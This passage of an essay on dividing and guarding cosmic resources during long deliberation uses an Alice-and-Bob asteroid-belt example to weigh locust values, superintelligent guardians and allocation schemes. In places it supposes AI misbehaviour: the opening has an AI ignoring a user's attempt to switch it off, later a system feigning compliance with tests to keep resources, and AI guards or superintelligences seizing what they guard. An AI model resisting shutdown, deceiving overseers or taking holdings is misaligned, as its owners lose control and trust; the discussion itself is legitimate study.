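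An AI that serves what people would want on reflection may ignore a user who tries to switch it off, if it concludes that she would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that the AI's obedience would depend on what people would prefer on reflection, but said they might want to enforce obedience in every case, to be safe.

Alice would have good reason to enforce it, because an AI that acts on a prediction of her wishes can decide how the belt is used before her citizens do. Suppose the belt has three possible uses, and the AI can secure only one of two asteroids. The first is worth 10 for any of the uses, while the second is worth 24 for computers and nothing for the others. If all three uses are equally likely, the second asteroid has an expected value of 8, so the AI takes the first. If the AI estimates a 60 per cent chance that the citizens will choose computers,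 the second has an expected value of 14.4, so it takes the second. After a few thousand choices like this, the claimed asteroids will be worth far more for computers than for the other uses, and the citizens will probably choose computers.

Nobody has disobeyed Alice in this example, and the prediction might have been correct. If she forbade her AI to bet on any final use, it would pass up the second asteroid, and a rival that wants computers would take it.

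Dai briefly considered a related danger, that a rival would use up things people would value to get things it values, and an aligned AI would copy the rival before anyone realized this was a mistake. He dropped the point because Christiano expected his own interim arrangement to end, perhaps within a thousand years, before anyone used most of the universe's resources. That timescale is less reassuring for the asteroid belt, which a fast-growing industry could use up in a few decades.

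### Values that only expand

An agent could have an even greater advantage if it wanted resources only for further expansion. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguished this from the wasteful races that everyone would rather avoid. An AI that wants paperclips would gladly agree to a slower race, since it can't make paperclips from a galaxy it has burned for speed. An agent with locust values, which wants only to grow and consume, might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so Alice can't offer it a slower race that it would prefer.

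Carlsmith thought competition might push other agents in the same direction. Anyone who starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over those who still see it as a means. Alice's AI seems especially exposed to this, because she has told it to gather resources without saying what they are for. During the debate, it will look much like an agent that just wants more. If she rewards it for what it gathers, she rewards both kinds of agent equally, and she may not find out which one she has until she asks for the belt. She could test it by occasionally ordering it to give up a few valuable asteroids, although a clever system might comply in order to keep the rest.

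The talk also listed less extreme advantages. Agents with good values may refuse to lie, steal, or use methods that cause suffering. Other agents may save effort by not caring whether their successors share their values. And an agent that doesn't stop to reflect may win even if it is mistaken by its own standards, which is the situation that claim-and-defer is supposed to guard against.

Carlsmith admitted that choosing locusts was a bit of a cheat, since he could pick whichever rival did most damage to the strategy-stealing assumption, and real competition might never produce such a rival. He was also unsure whether a locust world would be worthless. Its inhabitants would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent, and they might be conscious if consciousness comes with that kind of mind. But he found it plausible that such a world would be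 really bad, and he thought this was reason enough to prevent it.

Defence dominance would limit what locusts could take. A commenter on the talk thought defence dominance was about 80 per cent likely, because things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach quickly. On that view, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be easy targets, in which case defence would take far more resources than it seemed to. It would also matter a great deal whether someone could set off destructive chain reactions.

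However, defence dominance would also protect any stars that locusts reached first by burning more fuel. Suppose they get 30 per cent of the stars this way when defence is dominant, and all of them when it isn't. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44 per cent. The commenter's figure is about right if extra fuel adds very little speed.

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to limit how fast anyone may expand or arm. Carlsmith thought the best futures would need a good deal of this, but it also frightened him. He compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

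### A guardian on every probe

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented it as a call to slow everything down. The announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement about space mentioned in passing that every probe sent to settle another star might have to carry a superintelligent guardian to stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought developed this idea into a fuller proposal in August.

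The guardian's name, the nightwatchman, comes from Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people from attack. A government on Earth can punish offenders after the fact, but neighbours in other galaxies might learn of a conquest only after millions of years, and might then prefer to stay out of it. Forethought cites the observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

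Each nightwatchman would therefore enforce the rules locally, protecting property rights and preventing anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would have to be strong enough that nobody else in the colony could overpower it. It would watch large industrial projects, check what computers were running, and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. A probe could leave for another star only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and followed rules against wasteful racing. Otherwise the colonists could govern themselves as they liked.

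They could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce their contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run minds that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Without the nightwatchman, Earl could keep his side of the bargain for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens, although Forethought was less sure about this.

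Unlike the AI that Alice has been trying to build, this guardian doesn't gather resources for anyone or obey the people around it, so it largely avoids Dai's dilemma. Its job is to prevent a few things, some of which are easy to check for. It can see whether a departing probe carries a copy, but it is much harder to tell whether a computer is full of suffering minds. If developers can build reliable guardians only for rules that are easy to check, the colonies may have strict protection of property but weak protection from cruelty.

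The space supplement said that working out the exact bounds of torture and slavery might take an advanced AI serious reflection. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader asked why an AI that could do this wouldn't soon be able to settle the rest of moral philosophy, in which case people could wait for its conclusions before dividing up space. One of the scenario's authors largely agreed that people should use AI this way, but conceded that making AI systems good at philosophy might be very hard and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

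#### How reliable it has to be

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across every colony and the whole future, to be far below one. To keep it to one hundredth in a civilisation with a billion stars, each nightwatchman must have at most a one in a hundred billion chance of ever failing. Nobody can build anything that reliable today. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could eventually make it possible.

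If every nightwatchman has the same design, one bug could affect all of them. Different designs would fail separately, but using more designs raises the chance that at least one is flawed. In the table, each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw (an invented number).

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
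| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 63% | Almost zero |

If each design guards the same number of colonies, the average share with a flawed guardian is 1 per cent in every row. Someone who mostly fears local cruelty should prefer ten designs, because it is then almost impossible for every guardian to be flawed. But if a single colony could set off vacuum decay, one flawed design might be enough to destroy everything within reach, and ten designs would be nearly ten times as dangerous as one. Forethought cites an estimate of about 25 per cent for the chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately, while the commenter on Carlsmith's talk put it at about 40 per cent. The best number of designs therefore depends partly on whether vacuum decay can be triggered, which is still unknown, and partly on which disaster people most want to avoid.

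#### Changing the rules later

The nightwatchmen would accept new rules from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the news would go out from home to every colony. Each nightwatchman would presumably check a signature on the message, as Alice's probes do.

Updates would take millions of years to reach other galaxies, however, and the most distant colonies would eventually stop receiving them. Forethought expects few updates about new dangers to be necessary, since people should know most of the relevant physics before the first probe leaves. But if people keep improving their moral views, such as their views on which minds can suffer, the most distant colonies will still follow an old version of the law.

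Forethought calls the proposal a lock-in event. A code that forbids too much, or that nobody can easily revise, might stop moral and social progress. If it forbids too little, rogue colonists will find a way around it, and if it is too easy to revise, they may rewrite it. Some people would also object to living under this much surveillance, however good the rules were. Forethought argues that the alternatives could lock in more, such as filling the universe with one kind of happy mind, or letting a very wise AI make every important decision in each star system. The nightwatchman may be close to the minimum lock-in needed to avoid catastrophe.

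That seems right for what each colony does with its own star. The code lets Alice's citizens fill one system with habitats, keep another wild and go on arguing about a third. But it settles who owns the stars, because the guardians will defend whatever division of property was in force when they left. A citizen who thinks that division was unfair can't correct it by force, and can correct it by law only if the code allows her to. The code also rules out some aims entirely, including torture, though few people will object to that.

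The nightwatchman also wouldn't keep decisions open inside a colony. A reader of *AI 2040 Plan A* worried that religious believers would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread as people competed to look loyal. Another reader expected this to affect only a small share of the universe, and suggested a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't know what they are giving up. Forethought's narrow code contains no such rule. Adding one would protect the colonists' ability to change their minds, but it would also involve the guardian more in what they believe.

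Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread, and most of the people who ever live might live after that point. But nobody would then be there to stop the suffering inside a cruelly run galaxy.

The guardians also have to leave with the first dangerous probes. A slow craft that can't copy itself could probably travel without a guardian, but a fast colony might outrun or overpower any guardian sent after it. Forethought would therefore consider delaying departures until people have reflected on the rules and technology is close to its limits. That delay would bring back much of the pause that claim-and-defer was meant to avoid. If Bob launches a single unguarded probe during the delay, he may put part of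 the universe beyond the guardians' reach.

Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It doesn't trust any present government with this kind of surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It leaves open who would vote on the rules and how.

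## Who holds the claims and on what terms

Alice's citizens can spend three hundred years debating whether the asteroid belt should become habitats, computers or wilderness, but somebody has to decide on the first day who owns it, because whatever guards the belt during the debate has to guard it for someone. The owners will then decide whether to act on the debate's conclusion.

### The first division and the last

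Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493. Within 15 months, Spain and Portugal had agreed on a line through the Atlantic, with Spain taking new lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of that line. *Carving up the future*, an essay on how people might settle who gets what in the long-term future, points out that the negotiators had no maps and only the accounts of one voyage. Many still disagreed about whether Columbus had found a new continent. The essay warns that powerful groups may bargain over space just as quickly, long before anyone dismantles Mercury or launches a probe.

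On Earth, conquest has eventually redrawn most territorial boundaries. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argued that this could stop in space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, whoever holds them first can keep them indefinitely. The owners might sell or give away some stars, but he still expected the final allocation to depend very heavily on the first one.

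A small market shows why trade doesn't undo an unequal initial division. Suppose the asteroid belt has 100 icy asteroids and 100 metallic ones. Alice's citizens want habitats, so they spend three quarters of their wealth on icy asteroids and a quarter on metallic ones. Bob's citizens want computers and do the reverse. Each side starts with the same percentage of the icy asteroids as of the metallic ones and has no other wealth. They then trade freely.

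| Alice's starting share | Icy asteroids she ends with | Metallic asteroids she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 57 |
| 50% | 75 | 25 |
| 20% | 43 | 8 |

In every row, both sides gain from trading, because trade moves ice towards habitats and metal towards computers. But Alice finishes with about three times as many asteroids when she starts with 80 per cent as when she starts with 20 per cent.

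The first division would matter much less if the debate led Alice and Bob to the same conclusion, since either of them would then use the belt in the same way. Someone who expects reflection to lead people to agree can therefore worry less about who holds the claims. If people still disagree, they may strike a deal between worldviews of the kind Ord considered, but only the owners will have asteroids to bargain with, so everyone else will have to rely on arguments.

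MacAskill compared three ways to make the first allocation. Under "finders keepers", the stars go to whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. The third way is to follow a principle of fairness, but an allocation based on a misguided principle might last as long as one imposed by force.

An auction held today would distribute galaxies extremely unequally. One rough estimate assumes that the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies are worth as much in total as everything people own, or about $60,000 per person for eight billion people. A galaxy would then cost about $24,000. A person of average wealth could buy two or three, someone with $240 billion could buy ten million, and someone with $500 could afford about a fiftieth of one.

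### The same citizens under five sets of terms

Suppose Alice's and Bob's citizens have finished deliberating. Of the two populations combined, 45 per cent want habitats, 15 per cent want computers and 40 per cent want wilderness. The habitat group owns 25 per cent of private wealth, the computer group 55 per cent and the wilderness group 20 per cent. Alice's government favours habitats and had the power to take 60 per cent of the belt. Bob's favours computers and took the rest. The table uses these invented figures to show how much the terms affect what happens to the belt.

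| Terms | Habitats | Computers | Wilderness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each power holds its own claims | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A joint trust, run by majority vote | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Equal shares that people can sell | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Equal shares that people can't sell | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| A moratorium | 0% | 0% | 100% while it lasts |

Every row assumes that the citizens had the same debate and reached the same conclusions. The second row also assumes that the habitat and computer groups form a majority and divide the belt in proportion to their numbers. Other majorities would give other results. The third row assumes that the belt is worth as much as everything else people own, and that everyone spends all they have on asteroids.

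### Separate holdings and joint trusts

When each power holds its own claims, each government decides how to use its part. Citizens who disagree with their government get nothing unless it chooses to listen, which is why the wilderness group loses everything in the first row despite being 40 per cent of the population. This arrangement favours the values of whoever runs the strongest states when the claiming starts, and of whoever takes over those states later. If a dictator seizes power in Alice's country in year 80, he gets her whole claim. MacAskill thought that people likely to become dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, and that nobody could make them listen to opposing arguments. Separate holdings at least keep a dictator in Alice's country from getting Bob's asteroids too.

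LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends keeping liberal institutions, including property and contract, through the transition to advanced AI. It likens advocates of a radical break to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis. According to the paper, wages rose, inequality fell and political power spread instead, because the liberal institutions that had helped produce industrial growth also steered countries away from the worst outcomes.

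This is a good argument against abolishing property hastily, but it applies only partly to space. Liberal states could tax a Victorian mill owner, regulate his factory and give his workers the vote because the police could reach the mill. Under defence dominance, an owner with his own star system may be beyond the reach of any later parliament, which would leave him with property rights but without the politics that used to moderate them.

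A joint trust would hold the belt on behalf of everyone, and its members would decide on the final use. Its voting rule matters as much as its purpose. Suppose more than half of the citizens, but fewer than two-thirds, want habitats and computers, and the rest want wilderness. Under simple majority rule, the larger group can ignore the wilderness group. If the trust requires a two-thirds majority, the belt stays wild until the larger group offers a deal that enough of the others accept.

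A trust for humanity could also have very few trustees. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes a plan he helped write, in which the United States and China run a joint system for regulating AI. Other countries join as observers with almost no real vote, and receive data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth. If the same two powers ran a trust for the belt, everyone else might get a fair income from it but have little say over what the belt became.

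The plan does suggest a useful division of labour. Once people are very confident that AI systems are aligned, the systems take control of things like nuclear missiles, so that nobody can use them in a coup, while human governments keep making policy. Similarly, guards could hold the belt under rules that no single trustee can change, while the trustees decide what to do with it. But anyone who captured the trust would get the whole belt at once. A trust could adopt two of the safeguards that *How to make the future better* recommends against this kind of takeover within a country: buying military AI from more than one provider and having more than one branch of government oversee it.

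The law of the deep seabed offers another way to share resources without knowing what they are worth. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company or state that wanted a mining site generally had to survey an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The international authority then picked one half and reserved it for itself or for poorer countries. If Alice had to divide every group of asteroids she claimed in this way, she would have no reason to put the best ones in one half, because she wouldn't choose which half she kept.

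### Shares that people can sell

The epilogue of *AI 2040* gives each person a tradeable ticket to roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. This resembles the division MacAskill once imagined in an interview, and seems very egalitarian at first. Each holder decides how to use her own share, so people with a view that only 1 per cent hold still have some resources to devote to it.

But tickets tend to go to whoever will pay most. A citizen who wants a village needs one planet and can sell the rest, while one who wants as many happy minds as possible can use every galaxy she can afford. Some people barely care about a galaxy ten billion light years away, while others value it almost as much as a near one, so the most distant galaxies will tend to go to the most patient buyers. Free trade therefore favours aims that always benefit from more resources, especially when the people with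 those aims are rich.

The epilogue accepts that rich people would end up owning much of space and that a permanent underclass would remain, though its members would be rich by today's standards. One critic, who would otherwise welcome the scenario, thought people should refuse this part. The critic argued that whatever wealth people happened to have in the decade when artificial general intelligence arrived would turn into permanent cosmic inequality.

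The critic thought this would be much worse than some people having bigger houses. A second mansion adds little to a person's life, but a mind needs usable energy for every year it runs, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The owner of a single galaxy would still live for a very long time, so this argument is strongest for people who think each extra year is worth about as much as the last.

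A reader of *AI 2040* doubted that so many people would sell their tickets, or that anyone could afford to buy them out. Both depend on the price. Suppose the richest tenth of people own three quarters of today's wealth, or $360 trillion. If everyone else would sell for $10,000 each, the rich could buy all of their tickets for $72 trillion. If people wanted $1 million each, the rich could buy only about one in twenty of those tickets, even if they spent everything they had.

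The price would probably be high in the scenario. By 2035 each person receives a dividend worth about $1.6 million a year after adjusting for falling prices, so nobody has to sell a galaxy to cover living costs. Conditions were very different in Russia in the early 1990s, the critic's main example. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of Russian industry. But the rich would also have far more to spend in the scenario, and people could still sell because they didn't understand what they had.

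### Shares that people cannot sell

The critic first proposed banning all sales of shares, along with loans against them and thousand-year leases. The supplement on space governance had already considered making people wait before they could sell, but called even that somewhat paternalistic. The critic pointed out that many countries forbid people to sell their organs, and that Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits.

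Under this rule, each person decides how to use an equal part, regardless of wealth. Views that many people hold gain the most, as the fourth row of the table shows. But the ban also stops trades that would benefit both sides. In the market for ice and metal, Alice's and Bob's citizens would have to keep asteroids that suit the other side better. Allowing people to swap asteroids of equal value would solve much of this problem, provided someone could stop them from disguising sales as swaps.

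People whose aims depend on others' cooperation get less of what they want. A wilderness advocate who wants a whole region of the belt to stay empty gets only scattered asteroids with mines between them. A citizen who cares about how everyone else lives gets almost nothing she wants, because her share gives her no say over how others use theirs.

Some people object to equal shares because of what others would do with them. One reader of the scenario didn't want large parts of the universe to go to religious fundamentalists or other fanatics. Another replied that the most likely alternative was an all-out struggle over whose beliefs would win. People once fought many wars over religion, and agreeing to tolerate each other's beliefs has worked better than most other deals. The second reader also thought dogmatic settlers would probably change their beliefs within a few thousand years.

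The first reader preferred something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, which means working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, then acting on that. This would replace millions of separate owners with a single process. Its supporters in the discussion conceded that they couldn't yet describe it in a paragraph that most people would accept as fair. Whoever designed the process would also have more influence over the belt than any shareholder.

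### Jockeying for position

Any of these terms can change how people behave before the terms take effect. According to the supplement, if people expect bargaining power to determine their share of the future, they will compete for power during the transition to superintelligence instead of cooperating to reduce its risks. Alice might skip safety tests to get ahead of Bob, because having a slightly larger economy when resources are divided could gain her millions of galaxies permanently.

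The critic thought that tradeable tickets would have the same effect on individuals. If everyone keeps whatever they hold at the cutoff, people have a reason to take reckless bets now and to fight any safety rule that might delay a payout. The epilogue includes a provision that is meant to counteract this, which gives 10 per cent of resources to people who behaved altruistically. But someone has to measure altruism, and people who want galaxies will learn to score well on the measure.

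Equal shares that nobody can sell remove the reward for getting rich first, but Alice could still gain by influencing the rules, for example by lobbying over who counts as a person. To discourage that too, the powers would have to agree on the rules while neither knows which side will benefit, and that may be when they understand space least.

### Leaving it to no one

A moratorium leaves the belt without an owner until everyone agrees on what to do with it. This suits people who want wilderness and is worst for people who might die before the moratorium ends. It avoids path-dependence in the belt because no one has a claim there, but not at home, because the powers will negotiate at the end with whatever strength they have by then. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, America's economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy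 to China's is about nine times what it was at the start.

The moratorium would also have to last, and the same post cites arms control to show that such deals are fragile. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked for little more than two years before the United States left it. If a moratorium has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving a 300-year debate is about one in 9,000. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1 per cent, its chance of surviving is still only about 5 per cent.

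For this reason, the scenario's deal is meant to finish its work within a decade or two. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted much longer than most arms control agreements, but its members gave up little they could have used at the time.

### Releasing resources in stages

The supplement also suggests a compromise in which people allocate 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century, another 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. Those in power now would get enough to accept the deal, and later generations could correct a bad rule before people use it to allocate everything.

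The correction works only if later rounds don't repeat the first. Suppose Alice wins 60 per cent of the first tenth. If later rounds are auctions and she bids with her winnings, she may win 60 per cent of those too, in which case the delay has changed nothing. If every later round gives the two powers equal shares, she ends up with 51 per cent of the whole. The critic also saw this problem, and thought later rounds would need some adjustment for people who had used earlier winnings to make themselves more capable.

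The timetable for releases matters little at first, because a delay of a thousand years puts less than a millionth of the reachable universe out of reach. But if each gap were ten times as long as the last, the tenth release would come in ten billion years, when expansion would have carried most of the galaxies we can reach now out of range. Somebody would have to send probes to hold those galaxies in reserve long before then, and the probes would need a trustee.

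The critic's second proposal was to divide space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and later competitions or civic processes would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. If stars were evenly spread, the first shell would contain seven times as many as the original sphere, and the next would contain 19 times as many. Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would take about a thousand years to cross each shell, so negotiators would have roughly that long to agree on the next one.

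Today's wealth could affect far more than the first sphere, which is less than a billionth of a billionth of the reachable volume. That sphere includes the Sun, and whoever owns the Sun's energy could launch probes at every later shell or stop others from doing so. The proposal would therefore need separate terms for the solar system, perhaps with a trust that launches probes for whoever wins each round.

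Another reader thought people would break the scheme by copying themselves. If ten billion people share a round equally and one of them makes ten billion copies first, that person and the copies get half of it. Others would then have to copy themselves too, and everyone would spend resources on copies just to keep the same share as before. The reader suggested counting all copies of a person as one holder, and treating any attempt to force new people to share one's aims as a violation of those people's rights.

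That would stop the crudest version. But copies change, and after a century two of them might be as different as siblings. Never giving copies their own shares is unfair to those people, but eventually giving them shares rewards whoever made copies early. The powers could avoid the problem by listing every holder at the start and giving shares to no one else. Anyone born later would depend on inheritance or gifts, which would bring back much of the inequality that staging was supposed to prevent.

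### Whether anyone would honour the title

All these terms assume that ownership records will still matter after people build AI systems far more capable than themselves. Some critics find this absurd. They argue that property has always depended on an owner or state able to defend it by force, and that the Aztecs' claim to their gold didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. A superintelligence could take the stars regardless of the entries in a human database. If it did respect contracts, it could probably persuade people to sign everything away. A group of such systems might recognise one another's property but not humans'. And an AI that cared about people would have no obvious reason to preserve the distribution of wealth it found.

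*Dos Capital* questions whether anyone would respect private property indefinitely on the scale of galaxies, when it isn't clear that people will do so in the long run even on Earth. It adds that if AI systems can own capital, they will earn the best returns and eventually control nearly all of it. In that case, Alice's claim could remain valid while AI systems came to own nearly everything else.

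Defenders of property have offered two replies. One is that future AI systems may be aligned as companies are trying to align them today, to serve their users, obey national law and follow a published set of rules. Such systems would have no instruction to redistribute the world's wealth, and politicians and company directors would have little wish to give them one. Existing laws might then stay in force mostly because nobody had the time or power to replace them. The person who made this argument presented it as one possibility among many.

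The other reply comes from biology. Many animals respect territory without any courts, and John Maynard Smith used game theory to explain why. Suppose two evenly matched animals compete for something worth 10, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury valued at −30. If every animal fights when it arrives first and retreats when it arrives second, each gets 5 on average, because each is first half the time. An animal that always fights gets 10 when it arrives first but loses 10 on average when it arrives second and attacks the owner, so it averages 0. Animals that respect the first arrival do better, so the custom survives.

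The custom breaks down if fighters risk little. When an injury lowers an animal's score by only 4, an animal that always fights averages 6.5 and does better than those that respect owners. A superintelligence might risk almost nothing by robbing a human, so Alice can't rely on its restraint unless breaking the custom would also damage its relations with other powerful systems. Defence dominance helps her against outsiders, because attacking her would take a lot of resources whether or not anyone respects her title. It doesn't help if the AI that guards her asteroids decides to keep them.

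Even human successors might refuse to honour a deal they found outrageous. The person who estimated the price of a galaxy thought that if buyers paid too little, whoever was in power a thousand years later would cancel the sales or shoot down the owners' probes. Too little was perhaps less than 1 per cent of the world's assets for all the galaxies, which works out at less than $240 each. Extreme unfairness might therefore make a division less permanent, but only while objectors can still reach the probes.

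### Terms that expire

If Alice can't find fair terms now, she could try to make bad ones temporary. A reauthorisation clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless the parties renew it. An if–then norm commits people to act when a particular event occurs. For example, they might agree to open talks on ownership as soon as anyone can build a self-replicating probe. The parties can also sign an interim agreement that includes a promise to negotiate a permanent one.

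Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that this can work. Its founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, when nobody knew how valuable the network would become. The American company Comsat managed the system and had about 61 per cent of the votes. The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1970, but the new agreements opened for signature only in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973. They capped each member's share of the votes at 40 per cent, and by the end of the decade Intelsat's own staff had taken over the management from Comsat. In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company.

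The United States had accepted a smaller role in something it largely controlled. It had good reason to, since a telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and other countries could refuse to connect or could build a rival network. Alice would be in a stronger position, because once her machines hold the belt, she doesn't need Bob's cooperation to keep them there.

Other temporary terms have become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only five countries count as nuclear-weapon states, came into force in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Many of them thought a permanent treaty would make them safer, but they gave up the threat of letting it lapse, which was one of their few ways to press the five to disarm.

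Governments changed the rules for seabed mining before anyone had mined under those rules. The 1982 convention provided for a conference to review them 15 years after commercial mining began. Rich countries disliked the mining terms and mostly stayed out, so in 1994 governments negotiated a new agreement that met many of their objections and dropped the automatic review.

The if–then approach has a weaker record in space. Countries that joined the 1979 Moon Agreement promised to set up an international system to govern the use of the Moon's resources once exploiting them was about to become feasible. The treaty took effect in 1984, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Companies are now planning to mine the Moon, but no such system exists. Such a promise has little effect if the countries most likely to trigger it haven't made it.

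Spain and Portugal eventually replaced their line through the Atlantic with the Treaty of Madrid in 1750. By then Portuguese settlers had moved far west of the line, starting from the coast that the earlier division had given Portugal, and the treaty recognised most of what they held.

Whether a review changes anything often depends on what happens if negotiations fail. Suppose two powers, Alice and Bob, have promised to agree on a fairer division of the belt after a century, and Alice holds 70 per cent of it. If the old terms continue until they agree, as they did at Intelsat, Alice can keep her 70 per cent by stalling. If the claims lapse, both powers have to prepare for a race, which Alice will probably win because her machines are already there. If the belt is split equally instead, Alice has a reason to make Bob a reasonable offer, but Bob has a reason to refuse anything below half.

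Alice could also use the first century to make sure that the second goes as she wants. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. It then has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power, even though it never plans beyond the next period.

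The technology that makes this possible could also enforce a time limit. MacAskill thought that two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. Under such a treaty, Alice might order her guards to hand half the asteroids to Bob in year 100 unless both powers had agreed on something else. Bob would believe this only if Alice couldn't change the orders and he had inspected the guards before they left. Alice would also have to commit before she knew how much she was giving up, because she might refuse once she knew.

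## Whether the holders would still be free to choose

Agreements about what the belt is for can fail in the same way as time limits, because people bargain differently once they know who has won. Even if her machines kept every asteroid intact for three hundred years, the citizens who then received the belt might no longer be able to choose well, or might put off choosing indefinitely.

Christiano raised part of this problem in an appendix to his 2021 proposal to decouple deliberation from competition. He didn't expect anyone to separate the two completely.

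### Bargains that vanish once someone wins

Alice and Bob would gladly promise to treat each other well while neither knows who will win the belt. But if they take their time talking while their machines race for it, they may find out who will win before they agree, and the winner would then have less reason to make the promise.

The chance of a deal can disappear well before the contest ends. Suppose the winner will hold 90 per cent of the belt and the loser 10, and each power values its holding at the square root of its percentage, so the first few asteroids matter most. Winning is then worth about 9.5, losing about 3.2, and an even split about 7.1. While each side has an even chance of winning, competing is worth about 6.3 on average, so both would rather split the belt evenly. But once Alice thinks her chance of winning is above about 62 per cent, she would rather compete.

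If she values every asteroid equally, a 50% chance of getting all the asteroids is worth as much to her as getting half of them for certain, so she has no reason to sign, even at the start. This kind of deal therefore appeals more to citizens who want villages than to those who want as many happy minds as possible.

Alice and Bob could rush to a compromise, but Christiano thought that settling the details quickly might take them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted. He suggested a much smaller promise they might have time to make. Each would agree to be isolated, so that neither saw how the competition had gone until they had reached a better agreement.

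This works only if the negotiators don't know who is ahead. Alice can watch the belt through a telescope, and she could get a good idea from her tax revenue. She could keep a few negotiators isolated from the news, but then a few people would be deciding for everyone. Even if the negotiators agree on an even split, Alice may then learn that she holds 90 per cent, and something would have to make her give up the difference.

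Christiano's other small promise, to divide the resources later by predicting what both would have agreed to in ignorance, doesn't require anyone to avoid new information. But the winner probably owns the computers that make the prediction, and nobody can check the result because the negotiation never took place. If equally plausible models give Alice anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the belt, whoever picks the model decides who gets a fifth of it.

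He also imagined a version that needs no early promise. Long after winning, Alice simulates what Bob would have done if he had won. If she does this carefully enough, she can't tell whether she really won or is inside a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to decide how nice to be to her, so she has a reason to be fair. This might give the two powers the benefits of a bargain they failed to make in time, but Alice has to want to start the simulation after she has won, and she won't if she means to keep everything.

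### Persuasion

Christiano was more worried about persuasion. Alice's citizens can't just stop talking to Bob's, because they need to talk with other people to settle disagreements, hear arguments from those who believe them, and stay sane. But Bob can use the same conversations to mislead them, leave out awkward facts, or play on their fears. A loyal AI wouldn't solve this just by obeying Alice, since Bob may have changed what she tells it to do.

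Persuasion can also make the debate itself a race. If cleverer people can manipulate less clever ones, each side has a motive to get smarter quickly, even if both would rather change slowly. Once Bob has handed his thinking over to AI systems, Alice might do the same even if she doesn't trust them.

The two could split up and think separately, perhaps for a very long time. They would be safer from each other but would stop learning from each other. Either might have turned hostile by the time they met again, and Christiano thought it could then be very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology had reached its limits. They might try what he called exotic approaches, either showing each other detailed records of their histories or joining new communities that both had reason to trust.

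The holders could instead agree on rules against manipulation. These would hurt those who persuade best under the existing rules, such as people who can afford a lot of advertising, and so give them a reason to use their advantage before the new rules take effect. Someone would also have to decide what counts as manipulation. In 2021 Dai thought that a sane civilisation would already have many people studying this, but that almost nobody was.

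Another commenter worried that persuasion might become powerful enough to block deliberation between groups. Small communities whose members trusted one another could still think well, but outsiders would not believe their conclusions, so Alice could end up with a hundred good debates and still have no decision.

### Reasoning without a rival

If Alice's claim is secure, nobody can take the belt from her, even if she thinks badly. Christiano gave the example of a careless and not very effective community that, given enough time, will build a misaligned AI or drive itself insane. Normally, more careful rivals would gradually overtake it before that happened.

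Dai suspected that competition does much more than eliminate a few careless groups. He thought today's standards of argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to live as well as their neighbours. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to show what kind of people they are. He added that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can also disrupt them by accident.

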